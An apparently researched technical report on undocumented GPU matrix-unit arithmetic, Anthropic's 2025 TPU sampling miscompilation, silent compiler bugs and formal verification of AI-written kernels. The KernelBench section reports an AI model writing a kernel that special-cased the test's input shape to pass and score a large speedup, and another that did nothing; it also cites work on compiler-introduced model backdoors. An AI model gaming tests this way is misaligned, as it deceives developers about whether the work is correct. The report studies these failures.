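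On AMD's MI300, reversing the sign of every number being added can change the size of the answer as well as its sign. Khattak and colleagues added a product of 1 to a running total of 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ and got 1. With both signs reversed they got −(1 + 2⁻²³), because the chip rounds the shifted number down, towards minus infinity. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), who present a Microsoft Research simulator of matrix units in *MMA-Sim*, warn that this asymmetry can cause notable errors and biases in certain conditions. They also found that AMD had reduced the problem in the same chip's 8-bit instructions by changing the rounding. Khattak and colleagues saw little effect in their own test of the MI300, because the running total was usually larger than the products and the downward rounding then affected only digits of very low significance. The two findings are compatible because the size of the bias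 depends on the numbers a program adds.

Some of these undocumented choices have affected training. The MI210 and MI250 replace 16-bit inputs with zero if they are too small to be stored at full precision. Xie and colleagues connect this to losses of training accuracy that PyTorch developers had reported on that generation. Xie and colleagues also confirmed the low-precision accumulation of 8-bit inputs that DeepSeek's engineers had complained about on the H800, and found the same weakness in Nvidia's Ada generation, which includes the L40S. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips keep 25 places for 8-bit inputs instead of 13.

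Even on one H100, the 8-bit arithmetic depends on which instruction the kernel uses. The instruction made for this generation of chip uses a native 8-bit unit that keeps 13 binary places, so anything smaller than 2⁻¹³ (about 0.0001) is lost when added to a product of 1. An older instruction for the same multiplication converts the inputs to fp16 and uses the 16-bit unit, which keeps 25 binary places. It also splits the products into two interleaved groups. Two kernels that multiply the same 8-bit matrices on the same chip can therefore give different results for reasons other than the order of the additions.

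A chip that keeps more binary places can still give a less accurate result. Khattak and Mikaitis simulated a method that represents each high-precision number as two or three fp16 numbers. For sums of a million terms, the error on the simulated B200 was about a hundred times larger than on the simulated V100, even though the B200 keeps two more binary places. They suspect that truncation at the end causes the larger error, because the B200's error fell when they changed the simulation to round to the nearest number.

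### How researchers recover the rules

Nvidia's documentation gave researchers little to start from. Fasi et al. quote its statement that "accumulation order, rounding and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified". (Subnormal numbers are so close to zero that they lack the usual leading 1.) IEEE 754 would not have settled the matter. It strictly defines the addition of two numbers, but for longer sums it does not fix the order, allows extra internal precision, and does not specify when or how to round. Newer standards for short number formats do not require a particular way of summing either.

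The first stage is to design inputs for which different circuits must give different answers. To find the order of addition, Xie and colleagues put a huge number X in one position, −X in another and a tiny number y everywhere else. Every y that the unit adds before X and −X cancel is lost, so dividing the answer by y gives the number of y's added after the cancellation. Repeating this for different positions of X and −X reveals the whole order. Similar inputs show how many binary places the unit keeps, how it rounds and how it handles subnormal numbers.

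Researchers then turn the inferred rules into a program and compare its outputs with the chip's on random inputs. When the outputs differ, they study the failures, revise the program and add a targeted test. Khattak and Mikaitis went through this cycle for eleven Nvidia GPUs.

Crafted tests can find only features that someone has thought of, so a model must also be compared with the chip on random inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis rebuilt several earlier models from their published descriptions and ran them on 100,000 random fp16 inputs. For the V100, the oldest model's results differed from the chip's on 55.4 per cent of them. The results of their own model, based only on crafted tests, differed on 22.5 per cent. That model was mostly missing the chip's behaviour with 1.5 × 1.5, which nobody had thought to test. After they added it, the model matched the chip every time.

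Researchers have also written the arithmetic as logical formulas for an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. The solver can search for an input on which two candidate designs must differ, so nobody has to devise one by hand. Researchers used such a formal model to check two methods of getting 32-bit accuracy from half-precision matrix units. The newer method was meant to be more accurate but was less accurate for certain inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis list the solver-based work among the studies that correctly identified the V100's block size and precision, though it too missed the behaviour of unnormalised products. The solver's proofs apply only to the formulas, so tests on the chip are still needed to show whether the formulas describe it. Because the search also has no upper limit on its running time, Khattak and Mikaitis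 use general expressions that produce a suitable test for any format.

Later measurements have corrected earlier ones several times. Earlier tests suggested that the MI100 keeps three extra bits, but Khattak and colleagues found that it adds exactly. For one step on the MI300, the paper by Xie and colleagues gives 31 binary places. Khattak and colleagues measured 32 and noticed that the code Xie's team published also used 32, so the error was in the paper's description.

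### Hawkeye

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, set out to reproduce a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, so that an auditor could check a computation without owning the same GPU. Hawkeye covers three Nvidia generations: Ampere (which includes the A100), Hopper (the H100) and Ada Lovelace (the L40S). It handles fp16, bfloat16 and fp8. The researchers wrote kernels that call the matrix instruction directly on blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, and used five kinds of test:

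1. **Order of addition.** For each possible subset of the terms, the test fills the subset with numbers of about a million that cancel out, and the remaining places with about a millionth. It then repeats the sum with zeros in place of the large numbers. If the bits are identical, the unit adds up that subset before the other terms join. On Ampere, the running total and the first eight products form such a group, and the other eight products join in a second step. On Hopper, all sixteen join at once.
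2. **Internal precision.** The test adds 1, −1 and 2⁻ᶜ, and increases c until the small number disappears. On Ampere it survived up to c = 24. The paper calls this a 24-bit number including the leading 1, which would leave only 23 places after the point, but a surviving 2⁻²⁴ means that there are 24, as Khattak and Mikaitis found.
3. **Rounding.** Four sums place a small number near the cut-off. Ampere turned 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁶ into 0, although 2⁻²⁴ is nearer, so it drops the surplus bits. A similar check on the final result showed that the unit truncates there too.
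4. **Normalisation.** The test adds 1.5 × 1.5, 1.5 × −1.5 and 2⁻²⁴. The small product survived, which it could not have done if the unit had normalised the 2.25 first.
5. **Subnormal numbers.** The test multiplies a subnormal input by a large ordinary one and adds a small term. The unit does not restore the product to the usual form with a leading 1, and this affects which bits survive the addition.

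Bfloat16 needed two further checks because of its wide range. Ampere lets a sum exceed the largest 32-bit number partway through a block, as long as the result is back in range by the end. It also limits how low the shared exponent can go when all the products are extremely small.

From these results, Badash and colleagues wrote simulators that matched the hardware bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 blocks. They also report exact matches on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The simulators took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two matrices of that size on an Apple M4 Pro processor. A GPU takes about a quarter of a millisecond at the 527 trillion operations per second that Gond and colleagues measured for Nvidia's cuBLAS library, so the simulation is very roughly 200,000 times slower. Badash and colleagues argue that an auditor has to repeat a computation only once. That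 is reasonable for a few multiplications, but a language model performs hundreds of them for every token. Hawkeye also leaves out attention, and Badash and colleagues have not yet built the simulators into a complete model.

### An example that does not fit

The introduction to *Hawkeye* gives an example of the problem, a sum of four products: 65,504, about 0.001, −65,504 and another 0.001. It reports that the result is 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Later, however, the paper says that the two chips' architectures, Ada Lovelace and Ampere, have the same structure, and Khattak and Mikaitis found the chips' fp16 arithmetic identical.

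The exponent of 65,504 is 15, because the number lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. With 24 binary places, the smallest amount the unit can keep is therefore 2¹⁵⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Both small products are below that, so the L40S and the A100 should each return 0. An H100, with 25 places, would keep 2⁻¹⁰ from each product and return 2⁻⁹, which rounds to 0.0020.

The A100 figure could be a mislabelled H100 result. The exact answer is also 0.0020, so the figure could instead come from a kernel that did not use the matrix unit or that added the products in another order. The example is therefore not evidence that the A100 and the L40S calculate differently. Comparing an L40S with an H100 would illustrate the point correctly. The mistake does not affect the simulators, which Badash and colleagues tested separately against the hardware.

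### From one instruction to a whole library

Badash and colleagues say they need to know only which GPU ran the computation, and this is true for their own kernels. But a real program usually calls a library such as cuBLAS, which selects the tiles and how to split each sum, using code that Nvidia keeps secret. Even a perfect model of the matrix unit would give the wrong bits if it chained the instructions in a different order from the library. Khattak and Mikaitis say that their software does not try to match Nvidia's library routines.

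Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this second layer in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. They listed the settings that determine the order of addition in a matrix multiplication, such as how many products one instruction combines and where the kernel splits the sum. They inferred which settings cuBLAS uses from its timing and numerical results, then wrote open kernels that follow them. Except in cases affected by a logic error the team found in cuBLAS, these kernels matched it bit for bit on Nvidia's GB300, GB200 and H100 in fp16, bfloat16 and fp8.

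Yang and colleagues assume that each 16-bit matrix instruction adds its products exactly before rounding, but measurements by Khattak and Mikaitis contradict this. The assumption doesn't affect their result, because the rebuilt kernels run on the same matrix units as cuBLAS and so get the same arithmetic from them. To reproduce cuBLAS on an ordinary processor, someone would have to combine Yang and colleagues' account of the library with an accurate simulation of the matrix units.

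### What ten million matches can establish

Random tests that find no mismatch put a limit on how common mismatches can be. Khattak and colleagues work this out for the MI300. If they start by treating every mismatch rate as equally likely, then after N matches and no failures they can be 99.9999 per cent sure that the rate is below

p ≈ ln(1,000,000) ÷ N

For ten million matches, this gives an upper limit of about 1.4 mismatches in a million. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 4.3 billion sums of 16 products each, so a rate just under the limit would allow nearly 6,000 mismatches in that one multiplication. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't establish that.

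The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. A GitHub user, Ivan Komarov, found that an earlier version of the Nvidia models failed on extremely small bfloat16 numbers because it lacked the chips' lower limit on the shared exponent. Khattak and Mikaitis later measured how often a model without that lower limit disagrees with an A100. They found 6 mismatches in 100,000 trials in one range of very small inputs but none in a similar range, so testing only the second range would have missed the error. The MI300 model needed four revisions, and some of the faults behind them showed up as a single mismatch in a million or more trials.

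These models describe particular chips, and AMD's three generations show that earlier results are a poor guide to new ones. Existing tests speed up the work on a new chip, but Khattak and Mikaitis say that an expert still has to examine the mismatches and guess their cause, and that nobody has fully automated this step. Researchers also need to run instructions of their choice on the hardware. Khattak and colleagues have no model of AMD's CDNA 4, the successor to the MI300's design, because they had no access to a CDNA 4 chip. Outsiders would face the same obstacle with an accelerator that a company builds for itself and keeps in its own data centres.

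## What happens when a compiler and a chip disagree?

Knowing exactly how a chip does arithmetic is not enough to predict what a program will compute on it, because the compiler may change the precision of individual steps. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes in unusual detail how this problem affected its Claude models and how fixing it exposed a worse fault in the compiler.

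### How Claude chooses a token on a TPU

Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs, and aims for the same quality of answers on all of them. The software chooses each token by top-p sampling. It ranks the possible tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold (typically 0.99 or 0.999), and picks one at random. This rules out nonsensical tokens. Ranking is slow because each model runs on tens of chips or more, which hold different parts of the list. Anthropic therefore used a fast operation called approximate top-k, which finds the k most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable of them.

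The models compute these probabilities in bfloat16, which has only 8 significant bits. But the TPU's vector unit, which handles comparisons and other work outside the matrix unit, is built for 32-bit numbers. XLA, Google's compiler, can save time by doing some steps in 32 bits even where the program specifies 16. The setting that permits this, xla_allow_excess_precision, is on by default in Google's source code.

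Extra precision sounds harmless, but it can cause errors when only some steps receive it. Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400. In this range, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/512 (about 0.002) apart, so both probabilities round to 205/512:

| Token | Probability in 32 bits | Probability in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.401 | 0.4004 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.4004 |

At temperature zero, a program could find the largest probability and keep the token that matches it. If every step runs in 32 bits, A matches, and if every step runs in bfloat16, both tokens match and the program can take either. But if the compiler computes the largest probability in 32 bits and leaves the list in bfloat16, the program looks for 0.401 in a list whose highest entry is 0.4004. Nothing matches, so the most probable token is dropped. Anthropic's code was more complicated, but it also failed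 because steps that should have identified the same token as most probable ran at different precisions.

### The workaround and the rewrite

Anthropic's engineers noticed in December 2024 that Claude on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. By 11 August 2025 they had traced the problem to the precision mismatch and written a short program that reproduced it. The mismatch was not a bug under XLA's rules, since the setting exists to allow such changes.

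On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the precision problem and handled tokens near the top-p threshold better. The rewrite also removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

The workaround had been hiding a compiler bug. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, approximate top-k returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token. The same code gave correct results on CPUs. Engineers call this a miscompilation, meaning the compiler turns a correct program into incorrect instructions.

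Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code from that model on 4 September. User complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, so Anthropic withdrew the code from that model on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The engineers found that exact top-k, once too slow to use, now added little time, so they switched to it. They also standardised some other operations on 32 bits and worked with Google on a compiler fix. Exact top-k slightly changes which tokens fall inside the threshold, and Anthropic advised that a few users might need to adjust their settings.

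Two unrelated bugs degraded Claude in the same weeks. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long inputs. The other, a misconfiguration of TPU servers, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

### Why the evaluations missed it

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group of users. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer still records a success.

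User reports didn't reveal a cause either, because the three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which together looked like random deterioration. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The top-k bug was hard to study even after the engineers suspected it, because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026), from Google's XLA team, explains how this can happen on TPUs. When the compiler merges operations, the intermediate results stay in registers, the small storage slots next to the arithmetic circuits. An engineer who wants to see an intermediate result usually adds an instruction that copies it to memory. This splits the kernel in two, so the compiler arranges tiles, transfers and registers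 differently, and the bug may disappear.

One of their cases involves the same kind of precision change as Anthropic's. A program rounded numbers to 16 bits and subtracted the rounded values from the originals to keep the rounding errors. For 0.401 in bfloat16, the result should be about 0.0006. XLA kept everything in 32-bit registers and skipped the rounding, so the program subtracted each number from itself, and all 131,072 results were zero. When engineers split the kernel to inspect it, the numbers passed through memory in 16-bit form, which restored the rounding and made the results correct. The team now stops the chip at the start of the kernel, steps through it and reads the registers directly, which leaves the compiled code unchanged.

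Some engineers thought Anthropic should have tested individual operations better. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn on the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. Hearn noted that Anthropic's test program for the compiler bug only printed its outputs, and that the planned remedies relied on more evaluations. The criticism is reasonable, because comparing approximate top-k with an exact ranking is a far more sensitive test than a benchmark. To catch the bug, though, the test would have had to run on a TPU with one of the failing batch sizes. Bjarke Roune, who led the software for Google's third-generation TPU, considers XLA's test suite the most comprehensive of any machine-learning compiler's. In *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers* (2025), Roune infers that approximate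 top-k was a new operation that had received too little testing, and calls intermittent wrong results the worst kind of bug.

### How common such bugs are

XLA has nearly 200,000 distinct test cases, which amount to well over a million runs across different types of hardware. Cano and colleagues still report that their search has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs in the TPU version, with another 103 fixes under review. The vast majority of the fixed bugs produced wrong numbers without an error message. The team deliberately steered its search away from crashes, so this result does not show that most XLA bugs are silent. Of the bugs found, 43 per cent were in the lowest layers of the compiler, which assign work to registers and local memory, and 14 per cent were in the parts that convert between precisions or emulate formats the chip lacks.

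Evidence about other compilers comes mostly from public bug reports. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 296 issues that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. The compiler accounted for 138 of them, and among those 138, silent wrong results were almost as common as crashes. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers fixed bugs in the same compiler's first stage, which turns Python code into a graph of operations. *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers bugs in eight open-source projects, including XLA, TVM and OpenAI's Triton. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) reports new bugs that an automatic testing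 tool found in TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime.

| Source | Bugs counted | Silent wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 138 high-priority issues | 57 (41%) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 123 fixed bugs | 28 (23%) |
| Rathnasuriya and colleagues | 301 fixed bugs | at most 42%; the other 58% crashed |
| *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* | 25 newly found bugs | 10 (40%) |

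Silent bugs probably make up a larger share of all bugs than of reported bugs, because a crash is obvious but someone has to notice a wrong number. Precision problems are also common. Of the 301 bugs that Rathnasuriya and colleagues classified, 58 involved how data types were handled, such as hidden conversions that lose digits.

Some silent bugs depend on what the program did earlier. Compilers reuse compiled code to save time, and they sometimes reuse it when it no longer applies. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in PyTorch where a program first added 6 and 3 and correctly got 9. It then called a different function to multiply 6 by 3 and got 9 again, because the compiler had reused the code for addition. In another case, a compiled model kept using its old weights after the user had loaded new ones.

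### Finding bugs by comparison

Nobody can look up the right output for a neural network, so testers run the same program in two ways, usually once compiled and once not, and compare the results. This is called differential testing. The programs often come from a fuzzer, a tool that generates large numbers of unusual test cases. Roune built a fuzzer that turned each existing test into about twenty by complicating it in ways that should not change the answer.

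Deciding which differences matter is difficult, since even two correct runs often differ in the last digits. Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms but hides real bugs. Cano and colleagues found that early tests produced far more false alarms than bugs, and that engineers start ignoring alarms if even 5 per cent are false. The researchers had to choose inputs that avoided meaningless operations, such as taking the square root of a negative number, and make the reference program imitate the TPU's approximations.

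Sometimes the compiler's answer is mathematically better than the original program's. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* describes a program that turns scores into probabilities, adds them up and rounds the total down to a whole number. The compiler replaces the total with exactly 1, the correct sum for probabilities. In the original program, floating-point error can leave the total just below 1, so it rounds down to 0. The paper's tool counts the compiled result as wrong because the compiler is supposed to preserve what the program does.

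Google gets many of its comparisons with little extra work from an automatic tuner, which already runs parts of production models with many tile sizes to find the fastest. Cano and colleagues made the tuner compare the outputs as well. Changing the tile size should affect only the speed and perhaps the last few digits of the output. Ge and colleagues compare three runs: one without compilation, one freshly compiled, and one compiled after earlier calls. If only the last is wrong, the cause is something the compiler kept from those calls. They found 117 bugs in four frameworks, including 35 of this kind.

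Existing tools still miss most silent bugs. Li and colleagues ran five tools on versions of PyTorch that contained 77 known silent bugs, and together the tools found 26. They found none of the 15 bugs in the stage that builds the graph. Detecting four of those 15 required something other than a single comparison of outputs, such as repeated runs with different inputs. Most of the other 11 involved Python features that the tools rarely include in their test programs.

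AI agents have made it cheaper to search for compiler bugs. At Google, agents read the compiler's source code, write tests aimed at its weak points and draft small fixes, which human engineers must approve. Justin Lebar's *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (2026) describes a similar search by a compiler engineer who has worked on XLA and Triton. A few days after publication, Lebar estimated, with very large error bars, that a newly released Claude model had cut the cost of finding each serious bug to perhaps a fifth of what it had been. Cheaper searches should find more bugs, but only a proof of correctness could show that none remain.

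### Other incidents

Cano and colleagues describe two failures that reached users of Google's TPUs. In the first, a customer's evaluation results fell by a factor of 100 after a compiler update. To save a few bytes of memory, the compiler had left out a record of which parts of the output already held partial sums, so the program overwrote those sums instead of adding to them. Google's tests had flagged the bug a few days earlier, but the fix was not ready. In the second, a search system silently lost about 30 per cent of its top-ranked results. Engineers were already working on a fix, which restored more than 99 per cent of the top thousand results.

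Li and colleagues report that a silent bug in PyTorch's compiler also disrupted training, preventing OLMo, an open language model, from converging on a good solution. These failures were large enough to show up in a standard measurement. The top-k bug was harder to find because Claude's answers were usually still plausible.

### What an evaluation describes

An evaluation tests a model's weights together with the compiler, settings and chip that run them. The top-k bug affected Anthropic's own service but not Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms. Someone who tested Haiku 3.5 through Amazon at the end of August 2025 would have missed a bug that Anthropic's direct customers could encounter. A test on Anthropic's own service could also have missed it, because the bug appeared only at certain batch sizes. Code added to record a model's internal values could also change how the compiler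 builds the kernels, as debugging tools do.

A compiled model that keeps using its old weights is more worrying for safety. A developer could load weights with a safety fix into the compiled model and still serve the unfixed version. An attacker could also exploit differences between a model and its compiled version. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) demonstrates that a model can pass checks before compilation and behave maliciously afterwards.

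Anthropic's account gives no sign that the top-k bug made Claude dangerous. Small numerical errors tend to have little effect on average scores, as in Xin and colleagues' test of server load, so a benchmark result from one platform is usually a fair guide to another. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, where a few wrong tokens could matter and an average would hide them. Unlike a fault in a single chip, a compiler bug can affect every chip that runs the same compiled program, so replacing the hardware does not help.

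Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and by planning to run quality checks continuously on its production systems. Outside evaluators can repeat their tests on each platform, but they normally cannot see which compiler version, settings or batch size produced an answer.

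## Can the correctness of AI kernels, compilers and chips be proved?

A test checks a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input at once. For a kernel, the claim to prove usually has this form:

for every allowed input x, kernel K, running on machine M, finishes without error and returns S(x)

The specification, S, defines the right answer and may be a single line of PyTorch. K is the implementation, and M is a mathematical model of the hardware that defines what each instruction does. Formal verification means proving that K, run on M, gives the answer S defines, using software that checks every step of the proof. The result applies to M, and Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *LARK* that no proof inside the model can establish that a real chip behaves like it.

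Co-design makes M the hardest of the three to obtain. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) works with PTX because it is the lowest level of instructions that Nvidia documents. Its results therefore depend on Nvidia's software translating PTX correctly into native instructions. Outsiders have no stable list of TPU instructions to formalise, and for matrix units they have to rely on rules inferred from experiments.

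### Circuits and commands

Chip engineers use equivalence checking to show that two circuits compute the same function. A tool feeds the same inputs to both designs and asks a solver for any input on which the outputs differ. If the solver proves that there is none, the circuits are equivalent. Multipliers are hard for general-purpose solvers, so some tools use algebra instead. They treat each bit as a number, 0 or 1, and write each gate as a formula. A half adder, the smallest adding circuit, takes bits a and b and produces a carry c = ab and a sum bit s = a + b − 2ab. The carry counts double, so the output is

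2c + s = 2ab + a + b − 2ab = a + b

This proves the circuit correct for all inputs. The same substitution works for much larger circuits, although the intermediate formulas can become enormous.

Intel had a strong reason to adopt proof methods after 1994, when a division error in its Pentium processor cost it $475 million. In 2009 its engineers reported that they had relied mainly on proof to verify the part of the Core i7 that executes instructions, and had dropped coverage-driven testing there. The work took about twenty person-years. Matrix units don't follow IEEE 754, the floating-point standard, so their designers have to write their own reference specification, and outsiders can't repeat the proof unless the vendor publishes that specification.

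A correct circuit can still receive the wrong commands. Many accelerators have no conventional instruction set, and the host computer commands them by writing values into control registers. Instruction-level abstraction treats each command as an instruction and formally defines how it changes the accelerator's visible memory and registers. Hardware engineers can then prove that the circuit carries out each command correctly, and compiler writers can work from the same definitions. In the 3LA project (2022), Huang, Lyubomirsky and colleagues generated simulators and basic compiler support from these definitions. They ran complete deep-learning applications on simulated prototypes and found a previously unknown flaw in a published accelerator. These runs were tests, not proofs, but they show how co-design can help verification when designers write down the interface.

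### Proving a compiler's rules

A compiler speeds up a model by replacing groups of operations with faster ones, and it relies on each replacement giving the same answer. XLA's algebraic simplifier has 175 such rewrite rules. Google's developers check them with unit tests and restrict rules they are unsure of. In a comment in the code, they say they chose not to work through one difficult case of padding.

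In *TensorRight*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) proved 115 of the 175 rules for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions, 108 of them in under a second each. Covering any number of dimensions matters because a rule can hold in one dimension and fail in two. Suppose one side of a rule keeps the first half of an array along each axis, and the other keeps every second element along each axis, starting with the first. Both sides then set to zero every entry whose indices, counted from 0, are all at least 1. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, both sides give 1, 0. For a 4 by 4 grid numbered 1 to 16 row by row, the first side gives rows (1, 2) and (5, 0), and the second gives (1, 3) and (9, 0).

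TensorRight avoids checking an infinite number of cases by calculating a limit on the number of dimensions for each rule. Any rule that fails above its limit must also fail at or below it, so a solver needs to check only the cases up to that limit. For 110 of the rules, one case was enough. Arora and colleagues also proved a more general version of the padding rule that XLA's developers had avoided, so proofs can justify optimisations as well as rule them out.

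TensorRight covers true-or-false values, integers and real numbers, but it does not model floating-point rounding or overflow. Consider replacing ax + bx with (a + b)x, which saves a multiplication. Over the real numbers this is always valid. In fp16, whose largest number is 65,504, let a = b = 40,000 and x = 0.5:

- **ax + bx:** 20,000 + 20,000 = 40,000.
- **(a + b)x:** 80,000 is too large for fp16, so a + b becomes infinity, and half of infinity is still infinity.

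The reverse replacement isn't safe either. With a = 40,000, b = −40,000 and x = 2, (a + b)x is 0. But ax and bx overflow to plus and minus infinity, and their sum is NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result). If the compiler keeps the intermediate values in 32 bits, as XLA may do by default, both problems disappear. The safety of the rule therefore depends on a decision in another part of the compiler.

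The proofs are also limited to the rules as Arora and colleagues restated them. They don't cover the C++ code that applies those rules or the lowest layers of the compiler, where Google's engineers found many of the bugs in XLA's TPU version.

Translation validation avoids the need to verify the compiler. After each compilation, a separate tool tries to prove that the output matches the input. Driscoll and colleagues did something similar with Volta, which checks whether two kernels are equivalent. They used the TileLang compiler to produce pairs of kernels for the same matrix multiplication, one that used the matrix units and one that did not. Volta proved three pairs equivalent, taking between 4 and 79 seconds for each. Such a check would reveal an error in one version but not an error common to both.

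### Races between threads

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and their timing can affect the answer. A race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order. Programmers prevent races by inserting barriers, which every thread in a group must reach before any can continue. Zhang, Nie and colleagues describe an AI-written matrix multiplication with about 300 lines of PTX, in which one missing barrier lets a thread overwrite data that another is still reading. The kernel can pass every test because, on a given GPU, the reads may always finish before the overwrite.

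Threads can also communicate without a barrier. Suppose one thread writes 5 to a location and then sets a flag, and a second thread sees the flag and reads the location. On a GPU, the second thread may still get the old value, because the two writes can become visible out of order. PTX's memory model defines which values a read may return. Under its rules, the second thread must read 5 if the first marks its flag write as a "release", the second marks its flag read as an "acquire", and both choose a scope (a block of threads, one GPU or the whole system) that includes the other thread. In 2019, Lustig, Sahasrabuddhe and Giroux, all at Nvidia, turned the English description of this model into formal rules. They also produced a machine-checked proof that compilers can correctly translate the synchronisation operations of a version of C++ into PTX.

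Most verifiers for AI kernels avoid the full complexity of these rules by accepting only kernels that synchronise at barriers. If such a kernel has no races, the threads' order between barriers cannot affect the result. Volta runs one thread at a time up to the next barrier, records which locations it reads and writes, and reports any conflict. It uses symbols instead of numbers, so at the end it has a formula for each output. Two ways of computing softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, might give

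e^xᵢ ÷ Σ e^xⱼ  and  e^(xᵢ − m) ÷ Σ e^(xⱼ − m)

where m is the largest score. The factor e^−m cancels, so the formulas are equal. Volta proved this for versions of FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, in under three minutes each. It also rejected the last three of seven kernels in a widely cited Nvidia tutorial. Those kernels assume that neighbouring threads stay in step, which Nvidia no longer guarantees. They were written for an M that later changed.

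### AI-written kernels that passed their tests

Language models now write many kernels, and developers usually accept them if they pass tests. In KernelBench, a popular benchmark, a model has to write faster kernels for 250 PyTorch programs without changing what the programs compute. The benchmark checks whether each kernel's outputs match the original program's, within a tolerance, on a few random inputs of fixed size.

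*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The test inputs all lay between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. The kernel checked whether its input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed and scored a 374-fold speedup. The researchers added tests with inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and found that shortcuts of this kind affected 11.6 per cent of problems. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists another trick, a kernel that does nothing and relies on an answer already in memory.

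Kernels with ordinary bugs can pass tests too. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) examined KernelBench's softmax test, which spreads each row's probability over 393,216 columns. Typical correct values are about 0.0000025, but the test allows errors of 0.0001. A kernel with a missing barrier passed, as did one that skipped half its outputs and one that stored every value one place too far to the right. Even a kernel that wrote only zeros would be close enough. Yet a correct textbook matrix multiplication failed another test because it added the products in a different order from PyTorch, which made one result differ by 53.5.

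*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) reports the largest audit, which tested 2,638 AI-written kernels that another project had accepted. Of these, 39.5 per cent failed checks that involve no numerical tolerance. Most of the failing kernels mishandled NaN or infinity, for example by returning an ordinary number where PyTorch returns NaN. Without the NaN and infinity check, the share falls to 8.7 per cent. Some users will never supply such inputs, so 39.5 per cent overstates how often the kernels would fail in ordinary use. But NaN often signals that a training run has gone wrong, and a kernel that replaces it with a plausible number hides the fault. The kernels came from a set of training examples, so the figures may not apply to kernels written by the best models of late 2026.

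### Proofs written by AI

By late 2026 several systems could replace such tests with proofs, and AI agents wrote most of the proofs. *LARK* describes one built on Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step. People define the GPU model and the meaning of each instruction before the kernel arrives. For each kernel, LARK then works in three stages:

1. It proves that the kernel has no races, so that Lean can treat the threads as if they ran one after another.
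2. An AI agent divides the kernel into segments, such as the body of a loop, and proves that the divided version is equivalent to the original.
3. Agents prove that the segments together compute the same function as the PyTorch program.

Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so an agent can't get a wrong kernel accepted with a bad argument. LARK rejected all 42 kernels that the researchers had deliberately broken. It also verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used open-source projects. It rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel, because it contained a race. Testing could not detect the race because the program discards the value it reads. The race was harmless, but LARK rejects harmless races too.

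Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier system, ProofWright, in which AI agents annotate kernels for an existing verification tool. Martínez and Sorensen instead had agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language that produces GPU code only once the proofs are complete. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) work with 32-bit floating-point numbers instead of real numbers.

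| System | Arithmetic in the proof | Results on AI-written kernels |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWright | Integers or real numbers | Of KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks, 74% proved memory-safe and race-free, 14% proved equivalent to PyTorch |
| Volta | Real numbers | One convolution and three matrix multiplications proved equivalent to a reference kernel |
| Kuiper | Exact, or approximate without an error limit | All 100 of the simplest KernelBench tasks |
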